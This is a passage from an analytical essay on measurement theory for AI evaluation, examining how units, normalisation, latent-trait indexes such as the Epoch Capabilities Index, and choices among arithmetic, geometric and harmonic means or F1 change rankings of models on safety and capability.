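In another illustrative example, model A scores 90 for safety and 60 for capability, and model B scores 70 and 82. B has the higher arithmetic mean and the higher geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two scores). The laboratory could have reported capability out of 50 instead of 100, or corrected the safety scores for guessing.

| | A | B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
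|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw scores** | (90, 60) | (70, 82) | A 75, B 76 | A 73.5, B 75.8 |
| **Capability out of 50** | (90, 30) | (70, 41) | A 60, B 55.5 | A 52.0, B 53.6 |
| **Safety corrected for guessing** | (80, 60) | (40, 82) | A 70, B 61 | A 69.3, B 57.3 |

If capability is scored out of 50 instead of 100, B's lead in capability shrinks from 22 points to 11, while A's lead in safety is still 20, so A has the higher arithmetic mean. The ranking by geometric mean depends only on the ratios between the scores. B's capability is 1.37 times A's on either scale, and A's safety is 1.29 times B's, so B still has the higher geometric mean.

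The correction for guessing makes sense if the safety test shows a model pairs of replies and asks which one is safer. Tossing a coin would score 50, so the laboratory turns 50 into 0 and keeps 100 at 100, and a score of s becomes 2s − 100. This changes both the zero and the unit. Moving the zero lowers both models' arithmetic means by the same amount and can't reorder them, but doubling the scores increases A's lead in safety from 20 points to 40. Doubling can't reorder the geometric means, but moving the zero can, and it makes A's safety score twice B's. A is now ahead on both means, as it would be after the correction for a four-option test, which has a guessing rate of 25%.

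The correction makes sense if the safety score should show how well a model can tell safe replies from unsafe ones, because a model that does no better than chance should then score zero. But if the company will use the model to choose between pairs of replies just like those in the test, the raw score of 70 is the percentage of choices it will get right, and the correction would obscure that.

Stevens's rule that an interval scale allows arithmetic means covers only averages of numbers on one scale. Ferrante and colleagues compare five temperatures from Paris with five from Rome. The arithmetic means are 10.4 and 11.2 in Celsius and 50.7 and 52.2 in Fahrenheit, so Rome is warmer either way. The geometric mean, however, is higher for Paris in Celsius and for Rome in Fahrenheit. The arithmetic comparison holds because all the temperatures are converted together. Safety and capability have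 separate scales, and a laboratory can change the unit of one without changing the other, so their arithmetic mean isn't necessarily meaningful even if both are ratio scales. They would also need a common unit, such as money.

If nothing fixes either the units or the zeros, two separate interval scales don't contain the information a rule needs to give up some safety for enough capability. An analyst can turn the safety scores of 90 and 70 into any other two numbers in the same order by choosing a new unit and zero, and she can do the same with the capability scores. A rule that gives the same answer after every such change must therefore settle all conflicts between a safer model and a more capable one in the same way, either always picking the safer model or always picking the more capable one. It couldn't always declare a tie, because B would then tie with both A and a model that scores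 80 and 50, although A beats that model on both criteria.

### Normalisation

Analysts often try to remove arbitrary units by normalising each model's score against the other models' scores. Min-max normalisation sets the lowest score on each criterion to 0 and the highest to 1, and spaces the rest in proportion. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a model's score is above or below the average. Both methods give the same result whatever unit and zero the laboratory started with.

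Min-max normalisation and z-scores make the ranking depend on which other models are in the comparison. With only A and B, min-max normalisation gives one model (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), so they tie. If we add a model with 40 for safety and 70 for capability, B beats A by 0.80 to 0.50. If we instead add one with 80 for safety and 20 for capability, A beats B by 0.82 to 0.50. Neither added model is a serious candidate, since B dominates the first and A dominates the second. Z-scores produce the same reversal, with B ahead by 0.71 to −0.02 in the first case and A ahead by 0.73 to −0.07 in the second.

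The new models change the result because they change the range of the scores. With the first one included, min-max normalisation makes 50 points of safety count as much as 22 points of capability, since those are the full ranges. With the second, 20 points of safety count as much as 62 of capability. A developer could exploit this by entering a bad model that widens the range on the criterion where a rival does best.

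Normalisation also can't improve the scale it starts from. Ferrante and colleagues point out that conclusions from z-scores are meaningful only if the original scores are at least on an interval scale, so standardising letter grades for safety doesn't make the steps between them equal. Normalisation doesn't make scores suitable for a geometric mean either. Z-scores can be negative, and a geometric mean requires non-negative numbers. After min-max normalisation, the worst model on either criterion gets a geometric mean of zero, however good it is on the other.

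A laboratory can keep scores from depending on other models by using fixed reference points, such as 0 for random guessing and 100 for a human expert. Adding new models then doesn't change how the old ones rank against each other. But the reference points determine how much capability makes up for a lost point of safety, so the laboratory still has to argue that improving from random guessing to expert performance is equally valuable on both tests.

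### Is the geometric mean the correct summary?

Computer engineers faced a similar problem when they compared how long machines took to run a set of programs, relative to a reference machine. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace showed that taking the arithmetic mean of these relative times leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean.

Averaging relative times can make either of two machines look slower, depending on which is the reference. Suppose machine X runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and machine Y takes 20 seconds for each. Relative to X, Y's times are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 0.5 and 2, so X also looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 whichever machine is the reference.

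The paper recommends the geometric mean only for averaging normalised results, although its subtitle calls this "the correct way to summarize benchmark results". Even then, the geometric mean guarantees only consistency. Someone who runs each program once waits 50 seconds with X and 40 with Y, so Y is better for her even though their geometric means are equal. Her waiting times can be added because seconds are a common unit, which normalising removes.

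The argument is even weaker for safety and capability. It requires a true zero on both criteria, and even that may not be enough. A's failure rates are 10% on the safety test and 40% on the capability test, while B's are 30% and 18%. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 20% for A and 23.2% for B, so A is better on this measure, although B was better on the geometric mean of the success rates. Both kinds of rate have a natural zero. The arithmetic mean ranks A and B the same way with either rate, because average success and average failure always add up to 100%.

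The freedom to change units also doesn't require equal weights. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to a power before multiplying, and changing the units doesn't affect its ranking either. With powers of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for capability, A beats B by 76.5 to 74.6.

The choice of mean has changed the conclusions of real experiments. Ferrante and colleagues recount an example from search-engine research that Stephen Robertson discussed. Blind feedback, which adds words from the top results to a query, raised the arithmetic mean of a standard measure but lowered the geometric mean. Robertson saw no reason to think that either version of the measure had equal intervals, and concluded that the two measure different things. He also suggested testing a result's robustness by seeing how easily one can find a transformation of the scores that overturns it.

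### The dispute over search engines

AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory, as Perrier complains, but researchers in information retrieval, who study search engines, have argued over it at length. One of their measures is reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. The score is 1 if that result comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 1/3 if it comes third.

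Ferrante and colleagues compare two systems on two queries. The first system finds its first relevant result at position 1 for one query and position 4 for the other, while the second finds it at position 2 for both. The first system has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.625 against 0.5) but the worse mean position (2.5 against 2). Ferrante and colleagues conclude that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale, because its steps are unequal, and that it should not be averaged.

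Their remedy is to list every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results up to a given length, order the patterns by the original measure, and replace each score with its rank, so that the steps between consecutive scores are equal. When they tried this on seven common measures with several standard test collections, it changed, on average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. Some differences lost significance and others gained it.

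They also found that averaging can go wrong even when the steps are equal. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. When systems return the same number of documents for a query, both measures rank them identically, by how many of those documents are relevant. But after averaging over all the queries in one collection, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.86, because the unit of recall varies between queries. Finding one more relevant document adds 1 to the score if only one exists and 1/3 if there are three. The capability unit causes the same problem in the comparison of models A and B, and the problem can affect any benchmark average over tests of different kinds.

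Moffat rejects the demand for equal steps. Suppose a university has four ranks of professor, paid $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the steps between them are unequal, but if ten professors earn $8,250 a week in total, it is still proper to say that their average salary is $825. On this view, a measure of search quality is sound if its values reflect how useful each page is to users. If market research showed that users would pay one cent for a page with a relevant result at the top, half a cent if it came second, and a third of a cent if it came third, mean reciprocal rank would be the average payment. Making the steps equal would distort the measure, because a drop from position 1 to 2 would count the same as a drop from 99 to 100.

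Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, answered that Moffat had confused two senses of "meaningful". A good reason for choosing a set of numbers makes them plausible, but it does not show that conclusions drawn from them stay true under permitted changes of scale. The three also argued that equal spacing is part of the definition of an interval scale because it follows from the solvability condition. This condition requires that, for any two unequal differences, some objects reproduce the smaller difference within the larger.

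Moffat has the better argument about equal spacing. Solvability is one of the assumptions theorists use to prove that a scale exists. It concerns the objects that the scale covers and doesn't require the observed values to be evenly spaced. Ferrante and colleagues average Paris temperatures of 2, 2, 4, 8 and 36 degrees, although these are unevenly spaced. Similarly, a salary is an amount of money whether or not anyone earns $925.

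But Moffat's defence depends on a condition that he doesn't show to hold. The search company's prices are invented. In the experiments he cites, people chose which of two result pages they preferred, which is evidence of how they rank the pages but little evidence of how large the differences are. He also accepts that a $50 raise for the lowest-paid professor may bring as much utility as a $100 raise for the next rank, so even a sound scale of money may not measure usefulness.

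Ferrante and colleagues show that the spacing affects many conclusions and so needs a defence, but not that equal spacing is right. Treating each step in a list of possible pages as equally valuable is also a claim about users, and a rather implausible one. Giner (2023), in *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures*, thinks the two sides assume different theories of measurement. Ferrante and colleagues take the representational view that numbers must reflect relations among the things measured, while Moffat's position resembles the operational view that the measuring procedure gives the numbers their meaning.

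A safety team that grades incidents from 1 to 5 and averages the grades faces the same problem as the search engineers. If it has evidence that a grade 5 incident does a thousand times as much harm as a grade 1, it should average the harm instead of the grades. Without such evidence, it is guessing that each step from 1 to 5 adds the same amount of harm, and it should check whether its conclusions hold under other guesses.

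### Does the Epoch Capabilities Index have equal steps?

A statement such as "the best models improve by 15 points a year" is meaningful only if the scores form an interval scale, on which a point is the same amount wherever it occurs. People make such statements about the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. Each AI model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

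score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer then searches for the values that best fit the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the curve starts at zero, guessing matters here too. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that relies on the index, Epoch AI first rescales benchmark scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

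Ho and colleagues point out that the fit stays just as good if one adds a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by a constant and adjusts the slopes to match. An interval scale permits these same changes. Epoch AI uses this freedom to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If it had chosen 100 and 200, growth of 15 points a year would have been 75. The number 15 is therefore arbitrary, but it is meaningful to say that the best models improve each year by three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, because that is true on both scales. Epoch AI warns that absolute values and slopes mean nothing by themselves, while changes in slope show that progress has sped up or slowed down. It adds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

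This last claim depends on the logistic curve. Suppose we replace each capability C by X = e^C and each difficulty D by Y = e^D. The formula becomes

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α),

which predicts every benchmark score exactly as before. In the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the first step (0.47) is larger than the second (0.37). On the new scale the three models have 6.1, 9.8 and 14.2, and the second step is larger. No benchmark result could show which scale has the "real" equal steps. The ambiguity is the same as with sums and products of safety and capability, where the scales are unique only once someone has decided to add.

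There are still reasons to prefer the original version. Ho and colleagues assume that a benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is much too easy or much too hard. Equal steps in capability then correspond to roughly equal score gains in the middle range of any one benchmark. This convention is sensible and gives "15 points a year" a definite meaning.

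They also compare the scale with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. Capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.62 for the median single benchmark. This supports the view that the index captures something beyond its own benchmarks. But because the relationship is logarithmic, equal steps in capability correspond to equal multiples of task length. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that about five points corresponded to a doubling, so a gain of 15 points a year would mean that horizons grow eightfold each year. Ten points at the top of the scale therefore add far more hours to the work a model can take over than ten at the bottom. Epoch AI accepts that the things people care about need not be linear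 in the index's units.

The index therefore has an interval scale relative to a convention. Rankings of models don't depend on that convention, but claims that progress has sped up do, and Robertson's test is a good way to check those claims. *Frontier Lag* runs a similar check by replacing the ECI with a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis for the 55% of papers where this is possible, and the direction of its results on two hypotheses stays the same. The audit also uses a cut-off of 12 ECI points, which depends on how the scale is spaced.

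### Are latent-trait models measurement?

The ECI is a latent-trait model that estimates a hidden quantity from performance on many tests. Psychologists developed such models, under the name item response theory, to measure people's abilities.

The case for calling this measurement is strongest for the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which all slopes are equal. The log-odds that an AI model solves a test item (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are then the model's capability minus the item's difficulty, C − D. On any item, the log-odds of two models differ by C_A − C_B, because the difficulty cancels, so the comparison does not depend on which items the tester picked. The number of items solved also contains all the information that the answers provide about a model's capability, because in the logarithm of the probability of a particular set of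 right and wrong answers, the only term that involves both the answers and C is C multiplied by the number of right answers.

The textbook *AI Measurement Science* cites these properties to explain why the Rasch model has a special status as "the measurement model". The Rasch model also resembles the additive representations of utility, with AI models and items in place of safety and capability, so the cancellation conditions apply to it. A table of results can fail these conditions, so the numbers the model assigns aren't automatically justified.

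The ECI gives up part of this by letting slopes differ. The gap in log-odds between two models is now α_b(C_A − C_B), so it is wider on some benchmarks than on others. *AI Measurement Science* contrasts the prescriptive approach of the Rasch school with the descriptive approach of general item response theory. When an item doesn't fit the Rasch model, a prescriptive tester treats the item as faulty and may drop it, while a descriptive tester looks for a more flexible model. Epoch AI is closer to the descriptive approach, since it wants benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, and doesn't list fit among its criteria. That seems right for an index of useful capability, because nobody should drop an important programming test when its results don't match those of other tests. However, the index then depends more on which tests it includes.

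A more basic objection is that capability may not be one quantity. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't cleanly capture it and that they assume one for simplicity. Their fit is good overall, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. In an even clearer case from Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3-mini, in certain settings, both have an ECI of 138.6, but one scored 40% and the other 64% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

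A good fit is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any reasonable average would predict scores fairly well across several years of releases. Buyers usually choose between models released at about the same time, where differences in profile matter more. In the paper, the top ten models lay within about 0.2 units of each other, less than half a year of progress at the frontier.

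Defenders of the ECI can reply that many useful measurements summarise things that vary in several ways. The ECI can compare models tested on different benchmarks, which a plain average can't do, and its predictions can be checked, as they were for GeoBench, where they turned out wrong. These are good reasons to treat it as a measurement of general capability on a conventional scale when tracking the field over several years, but they don't show that a single property of the models causes all the scores.

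The reference points also don't give the ECI a unit that it shares with safety. Suppose a regulator takes the plain average of a model's ECI and its safety score out of 100. With the present reference points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 counts as much as 20 points of safety. If Epoch AI had given those two models scores of 100 and 200, the same distance would count as much as the entire 100-point safety scale.

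## What difference does the choice of average make?

Once a company has dealt with units and reference points, and scores every model from 0 to 1 for both safety and capability, it still has to choose how to average the two scores. Which model comes first can depend on whether the company uses the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean, or the minimum, which is the lower of the two scores.

### How each average trades safety for capability

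Let x be a model's safety score, y its capability score, w the weight on safety, and r = w/(1 − w), which is 1 when the weights are equal. A point is 0.01 on either scale.

| Rule | Score | Capability points per safety point |
|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic mean** | wx + (1 − w)y | r |
| **Geometric mean** | x^w · y^(1 − w) | r(y/x) |
| **Harmonic mean** | 1 / (w/x + (1 − w)/y) | r(y/x)² |
| **Minimum** | the lower of x and y | infinite if safety is lower, zero if capability is lower |

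These rates come from comparing a tiny gain in safety with the tiny loss of capability that exactly offsets it. The loss divided by the gain equals the slope of the score in x divided by its slope in y. For the arithmetic mean, the slopes are w and 1 − w. For the other two, it is easier to use the logarithm of the geometric mean and the reciprocal of the harmonic mean. Either change multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The logarithm, w log x + (1 − w) log y, has slopes w/x and (1 − w)/y, and the reciprocal has slopes −w/x² and −(1 − w)/y².

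The three means have the same trade-off rate when safety and capability are equal. If capability is twice as high as safety and the weights are equal, a point of safety is worth one point of capability under the arithmetic mean, two under the geometric mean and four under the harmonic mean.

All four rules are power means, which have the formula (wx^p + (1 − w)y^p)^(1/p) and a trade-off rate of r(y/x)^(1 − p). The arithmetic mean has p = 1 and the harmonic mean has p = −1. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. Values of p in between give other averages, so a designer can choose from a continuous range.

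Suppose a model scores 0.30 for safety and 0.60 for capability, and its developer can raise safety to 0.40. With equal weights, capability can then fall by up to 0.10 without lowering the arithmetic mean. The limit is 0.15 for the geometric mean, 0.20 for the harmonic mean and 0.30 for the minimum.

### Why independence can't settle the choice

A company can't use the conditions for a sum to choose between the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. As long as the scores are positive, preferences that follow any of these means satisfy preferential independence and double cancellation, because the geometric and harmonic means also become sums when the scores are replaced by their logarithms or negative reciprocals, respectively.

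The company has to consider more than one actual trade-off, because a single one can fit all three averages. Suppose it would give up 15 points of capability to raise safety from 0.30 to 0.40 in the model above. That fits the geometric mean with equal weights, the arithmetic mean with a safety weight of 0.6 and the harmonic mean with a safety weight of 0.4. To tell them apart, the company can consider how much capability it would give up to raise safety from 0.60 to 0.70 in a model with a capability score of 0.30. With the same weights, the arithmetic mean implies 15 points, the geometric mean about 4 and the harmonic mean about 1.

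Independence rules out using the minimum as the combined score. When safety is 0.30, raising capability from 0.60 to 0.90 leaves the minimum unchanged, but when safety is 0.95, the same improvement raises it. Because the level of safety determines whether extra capability raises the score, no sum of separate safety and capability terms can reproduce the ranking.

Some softer rules come close to the minimum, or to the maximum for scores of harm, and still satisfy independence. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses one, called log-sum-exp, to combine harm scores from three language models that act as judges. The formula divides each score by 0.2, averages the exponentials of the results, then takes the logarithm of that average and multiplies it by 0.2. If the judges give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the combined score is 0.69, compared with a mean of 0.37 and a maximum of 0.90. When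 one judge's score is 0.2 higher than another's, a small change in the higher score affects the result about 2.7 times as much as the same change in the lower one.

*SHARP* gives each answer a harm score for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, subtracts each score from 1 and multiplies the results. If the scores were probabilities of independent failures, this product would be the chance that none of them occurs. Abhishek and colleagues call that independence a heuristic and don't claim that their scores are calibrated probabilities. They then take the logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum with one term for each harm.

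Both versions rank individual answers in almost the same order, but their averages can rank models differently. Over the worst 5% of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average harm is slightly lower than Qwen3-235B's on the logarithmic version (3.87 against 3.90) and slightly higher on the original one (0.971 against 0.967). These gaps are too small to be good evidence of which model is safer.

### A balanced model that no weights can put first

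Consider three new illustrative models. A is safe and not very capable, C is the reverse, and B is in between.

| | Safety | Capability | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.534 | 0.456 | 0.30 |
| **B** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| **C** | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.534 | 0.456 | 0.30 |

No model Pareto-dominates B, since A is less capable and C is less safe. With equal weights, B comes first on the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum, but last on the arithmetic mean. Changing the weights can't put B first on the arithmetic mean. With a safety weight of w, A scores 0.30 + 0.65w and C scores 0.95 − 0.65w. Those two scores average 0.625 for any w, so at least one is above B's 0.60.

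On a graph with safety on one axis and capability on the other, the straight line from A to C passes through (0.625, 0.625), just above B. Models with the same weighted arithmetic mean also lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. Because B is below the line from A to C, any such line through B has at least one of them above it, so B can't come first whatever the weights. Models with the same geometric or harmonic mean lie on a curve that bends towards the origin, so the curve through B can pass above both A and C, which would put B first. If the score is the minimum of the two values, the curve through B is a right angle with its corner at B.

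B comes first on the geometric mean for any safety weight between about 0.40 and 0.60, and on the harmonic mean for any between about 0.27 and 0.73, so it doesn't need carefully chosen weights to win on these curved rules. No weighted arithmetic mean puts B first at its current scores. If B improved to 0.63 on both criteria, a weighted arithmetic mean could put it first, but only with a safety weight between about 0.492 and 0.508.

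B still scores below A and C when each model is given the weights that favour it most. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, use this method, called "benefit of the doubt", to rate how efficiently organisations spend money on AI. For each organisation, the method finds the weights that give it the highest score, on condition that no organisation scores above 1 with those weights. Wong and colleagues explain that an organisation gets a low score only if others outperform it under every permitted weighting. Seven of their 39 organisations got a perfect score, several of them with nearly all the weight on one measure. By this method A and C would both get 1 and B would get 0.96. B loses under every weighting only because the method is limited to weighted sums.

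Whether B should win depends on how the company will use the models. If it can split its requests evenly between A and C, it gets 0.625 on both criteria, which is better than B. Such a company loses nothing by ignoring B if it cares only about these overall rates.

But suppose an answer is useful only if it is both safe and correct, and safety and correctness are independent for each model. Then 36% of B's answers are useful, compared with 28.5% for A, C or any mixture of A and C. The share of useful answers is x times y, which ranks models in the same order as the equal-weight geometric mean. This is a good reason to choose that mean, because it bases the trade-off rate on what the company wants. The argument depends on the assumption of independence, which the company could check by counting the answers that are both safe and correct.

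### Training on a weighted sum

The problem with B is more serious in training, where the scoring rule helps determine which model the developer ends up with. Developers often reward a model with a weighted sum of objectives. Suppose a training run could end in A, B or C, depending on the reward. C gets the highest reward when the safety weight is 0.49, and A does when it is 0.51. A developer who wants a more balanced model can keep adjusting the weight, but each adjustment either changes nothing or moves both scores by 65 points.

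A trained model might avoid this by behaving like A on half its prompts and like C on the rest, which would give it 0.625 on both criteria. But the reward doesn't favour this balanced result. With equal weights, the mixture earns the same reward as A or C, and with any other weights it earns less than one of them.

Replacing the arithmetic mean with another average is harder in training than on a leaderboard. A reward usually applies to a single response, whereas a safety score is a rate over many responses. If a grader marks each response 1 or 0 for safety, any transformation of the marks replaces 1 and 0 with two other numbers, and the average reward still rises linearly with the share of safe responses. To train for the geometric mean of two rates, a developer would first have to calculate the rates over a batch of responses.

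*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models with a summed reward and then evaluates them with a harmonic mean. The method teaches a model to decide when to look up safety rules before it answers. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5. If the prompt looks sensitive but is harmless, a safe response earns 0.5, plus another 1.0 if it is helpful. The reward also includes penalties, for example for faulty look-ups.

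The training set has 923 harmful prompts and 2,500 sensitive ones. If training simply added up the rewards, one point of safety on harmful prompts would be worth about 0.55 points of helpfulness on sensitive ones. But the algorithm also divides each reward by the spread of rewards across responses to the same prompt. When the responses to a harmful prompt differ only in whether they are safe, this division cancels the size of the safety reward, so a reward of 15 would have the same effect as the 1.5 used. The trade-off therefore depends more on the mix of prompts than on the sizes of the rewards, though few readers would think of that mix as a weight on safety.

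### Van Rijsbergen's derivation of the F-measure

The best-known harmonic mean in computer science is the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. Unlike most composite scores, it has a derivation from measurement theory. C. J. van Rijsbergen published the derivation in 1974 and included it in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his 1979 textbook on information retrieval.

He starts by assuming that a user's comparisons between pairs of precision and recall scores satisfy the conditions for additive conjoint measurement. Some function of precision plus some function of recall then represents the user's ranking of the pairs.

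The theorem doesn't specify these functions, so van Rijsbergen adds what he calls "extrinsic considerations". One is decreasing marginal effectiveness: a user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but refuse to repeat the exchange. The other is that users may value precision and recall differently, which calls for an adjustable weight. He then proposes

F = 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R),

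where P is precision, R is recall and α is the weight on precision. (He works with E = 1 − F, for which lower is better.) With α = 1/2 this is the F1 score, which equals twice the number of relevant documents returned, divided by the number returned plus the number that are relevant.

The geometric mean also fits a sum, has decreasing marginal effectiveness and allows for weights, so these properties don't single out the harmonic mean. Van Rijsbergen acknowledges that his model doesn't lead to a unique measure and recommends his formula partly because its special cases are easy to interpret.

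He also notes that Heine's measure, 1/(1/P + 1/R − 1) when written so that higher is better, follows from the same theorem. For a single query, it ranks systems in the same order as F1, but averaging each measure over several queries can rank them differently. Suppose one system has precision and recall of 1 on one query and 0.25 on another, while a second system has 0.65 for both on each query. The second has the higher average F1 (0.65 against 0.625), but the first has the higher average on Heine's measure (0.57 against 0.48).

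The weight has also caused confusion. Van Rijsbergen sets α = 1/(β² + 1), where β is meant to be how many times as important recall is as precision. He defines β as the ratio P/R at which the user would trade equal amounts of the two, but setting the slopes α/P² and (1 − α)/R² equal shows that β in his formula is R/P. *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) gives the correct ratio. Even with this correction, "times as important" is misleading. With β = 2, a point of recall is worth four points of precision when the two scores are equal, and a point of each is worth the same only when recall is twice as high as precision.

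*On the Foundation of Evaluation* (1986) resolves inconsistencies in the definition of the weight. It also argues that the weight can produce counterintuitive results and that measurement theory can't justify the measure. Powers (2015) goes further in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*. He says that the F-measure rests on a mistake and is unsuitable in most contexts, although he accepts that a harmonic mean is commonly appropriate for averaging rates.

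Ferrante and colleagues, who want search engine scores to have equal steps, make three objections to the derivation. First, nobody has observed an ordering of search results by effectiveness that the numbers could represent. Second, precision and recall are themselves measures of effectiveness, which makes the argument somewhat circular. Third, van Rijsbergen doesn't establish what type of scale precision and recall have.

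The most damaging of these objections is that no such ordering has been observed. Van Rijsbergen concedes this, and defends his assumptions as consistent, open to inspection and reasonable to interpret. His argument therefore describes a possible user, but gives no evidence that real users are like that. The objections about circularity and scale type matter less for the theorem, which treats levels of precision and recall as labels and constructs new scales for them. They do matter for the final formula, which takes reciprocals of the original numbers and so depends on where their zero is and how they are spaced.

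### The score for always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge, an AI agent safety benchmark, shows how badly F1 can fail as a measure of usefulness. It gives a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its headline score is the F1 for the "unsafe" label. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) calculates the score a model would get by always answering "unsafe".

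Such a model has a recall of 1, because it catches every unsafe record. Its precision is π, the share of records that are unsafe, so

F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In the current version of R-Judge, π is 0.527, so a model that flagged every record as unsafe would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models that produced valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

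Very cautious models benefit in the same way. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records as safe, the best result of any model, and got an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of them, but its other published results imply that it flagged nearly every unsafe record, which gives an F1 of about 0.70 as well.

The constant answer scores highly because neither precision nor recall gives direct credit for recognising a safe record, not because of the choice of mean. The harmonic mean gives it a lower score than the arithmetic mean (0.76) or the geometric mean (0.73) would. If the benchmark instead combined the share of unsafe records caught with the share of safe records cleared, the constant answer would score 1 and 0. The arithmetic mean of these, known as balanced accuracy, is 0.5, the same as for tossing a coin, and the geometric and harmonic means are both zero.

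The constant answer's F1 also depends on how many unsafe records the benchmark's designers included. It would be 0.18 if unsafe records made up 10% of the set and 0.95 if they made up 90%. Wang, Han and colleagues cite work from 2014 to show that this property was already known. A team that uses F1 can guard against it by publishing the constant answer's score next to the models' scores.

### Do the reasons for a harmonic mean state a preference?

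In their paper on looking up safety rules, Wang, Wang and colleagues report the harmonic mean of three scores: safety on harmful prompts, compliance with harmless ones, and accuracy on general reasoning tests. They explain in an appendix that people often prefer the harmonic mean for rates and for comparisons with several objectives. They add that it penalises very low scores, whereas in an arithmetic mean a high score can make up for a low one. They also say it follows a principle of "minimum dominance", so the total is high only if every component is.

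The argument for using the harmonic mean for rates works when the sum of their reciprocals has a useful meaning. A driver who goes out at 30 miles an hour and returns at 60 by the same route averages 40, the harmonic mean, because the total time is the sum of the two journey times. The reciprocal of a safety rate could be the average number of attempts needed to get a safe answer from a model, but the paper doesn't claim that users retry in this way, or that attempts at safety and attempts at reasoning should be added together.

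Penalising low scores is closer to a preference. With two equally weighted criteria, a model that scores 0.30 for safety and 1.00 for capability would get 0.65 on the arithmetic mean, 0.55 on the geometric mean and 0.46 on the harmonic mean. Anyone who thinks 0.65 is too generous has a reason to reject the arithmetic mean. But this reason supports every power mean with p below 1, and it doesn't justify making the trade-off rate rise with the square of the ratio or making the weights equal.

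The harmonic mean also responds most to small changes in the lowest score, which its defenders may not want. In this paper the lowest score is often reasoning, because some of the reasoning tests are hard. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scores 98.98% on safety and 80.79% on reasoning. The ratio of safety to reasoning, squared, is 1.5, so the composite score would stay about the same if the developers gave up 1.5 points of safety for one point of reasoning. Easier reasoning tests would lower that exchange rate, even if nobody's view of safety had changed.

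The units of a score also affect its weight in the harmonic mean, but in the opposite direction from the arithmetic mean. If a laboratory reports capability out of 50 instead of 100, the weight of capability relative to safety doubles.

In this paper, recalculating the results with an arithmetic mean leaves all six methods in the same order at each of the three model sizes, with the full method first. Ranking by each method's lowest score instead puts STAR-1-mix, a rival method, first at all three sizes, while the full method comes second, fourth and third. At the middle size, STAR-1-mix is 1.4 points better at reasoning but 14 points worse on safety and 11 points worse on compliance. Most people would probably still choose the full method, letting its high scores compensate for its lowest one.

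## Can models be ranked without comparing the units of their scores?

Every average of safety and capability sets a rate at which points on one score make up for points on the other. An analyst with no good way to choose that rate can discard the points and keep only the order. Each criterion then gives a ranking of the models from best to worst, and an election rule combines these rankings as if they were ballots. Changing a score's unit or zero point doesn't affect the rankings, and neither does any other change that preserves the score's order.

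Under pairwise majority voting, model A beats model B if more criteria rank A above B than B above A. If safety and capability are the only criteria, every disagreement between them is a tie, so voting settles very little. It is more useful with three or more criteria.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to HELM's results for 23 older language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For one subject, Formal Logic, they compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 on accuracy, running time and answer length, treating shorter times and answers as better.

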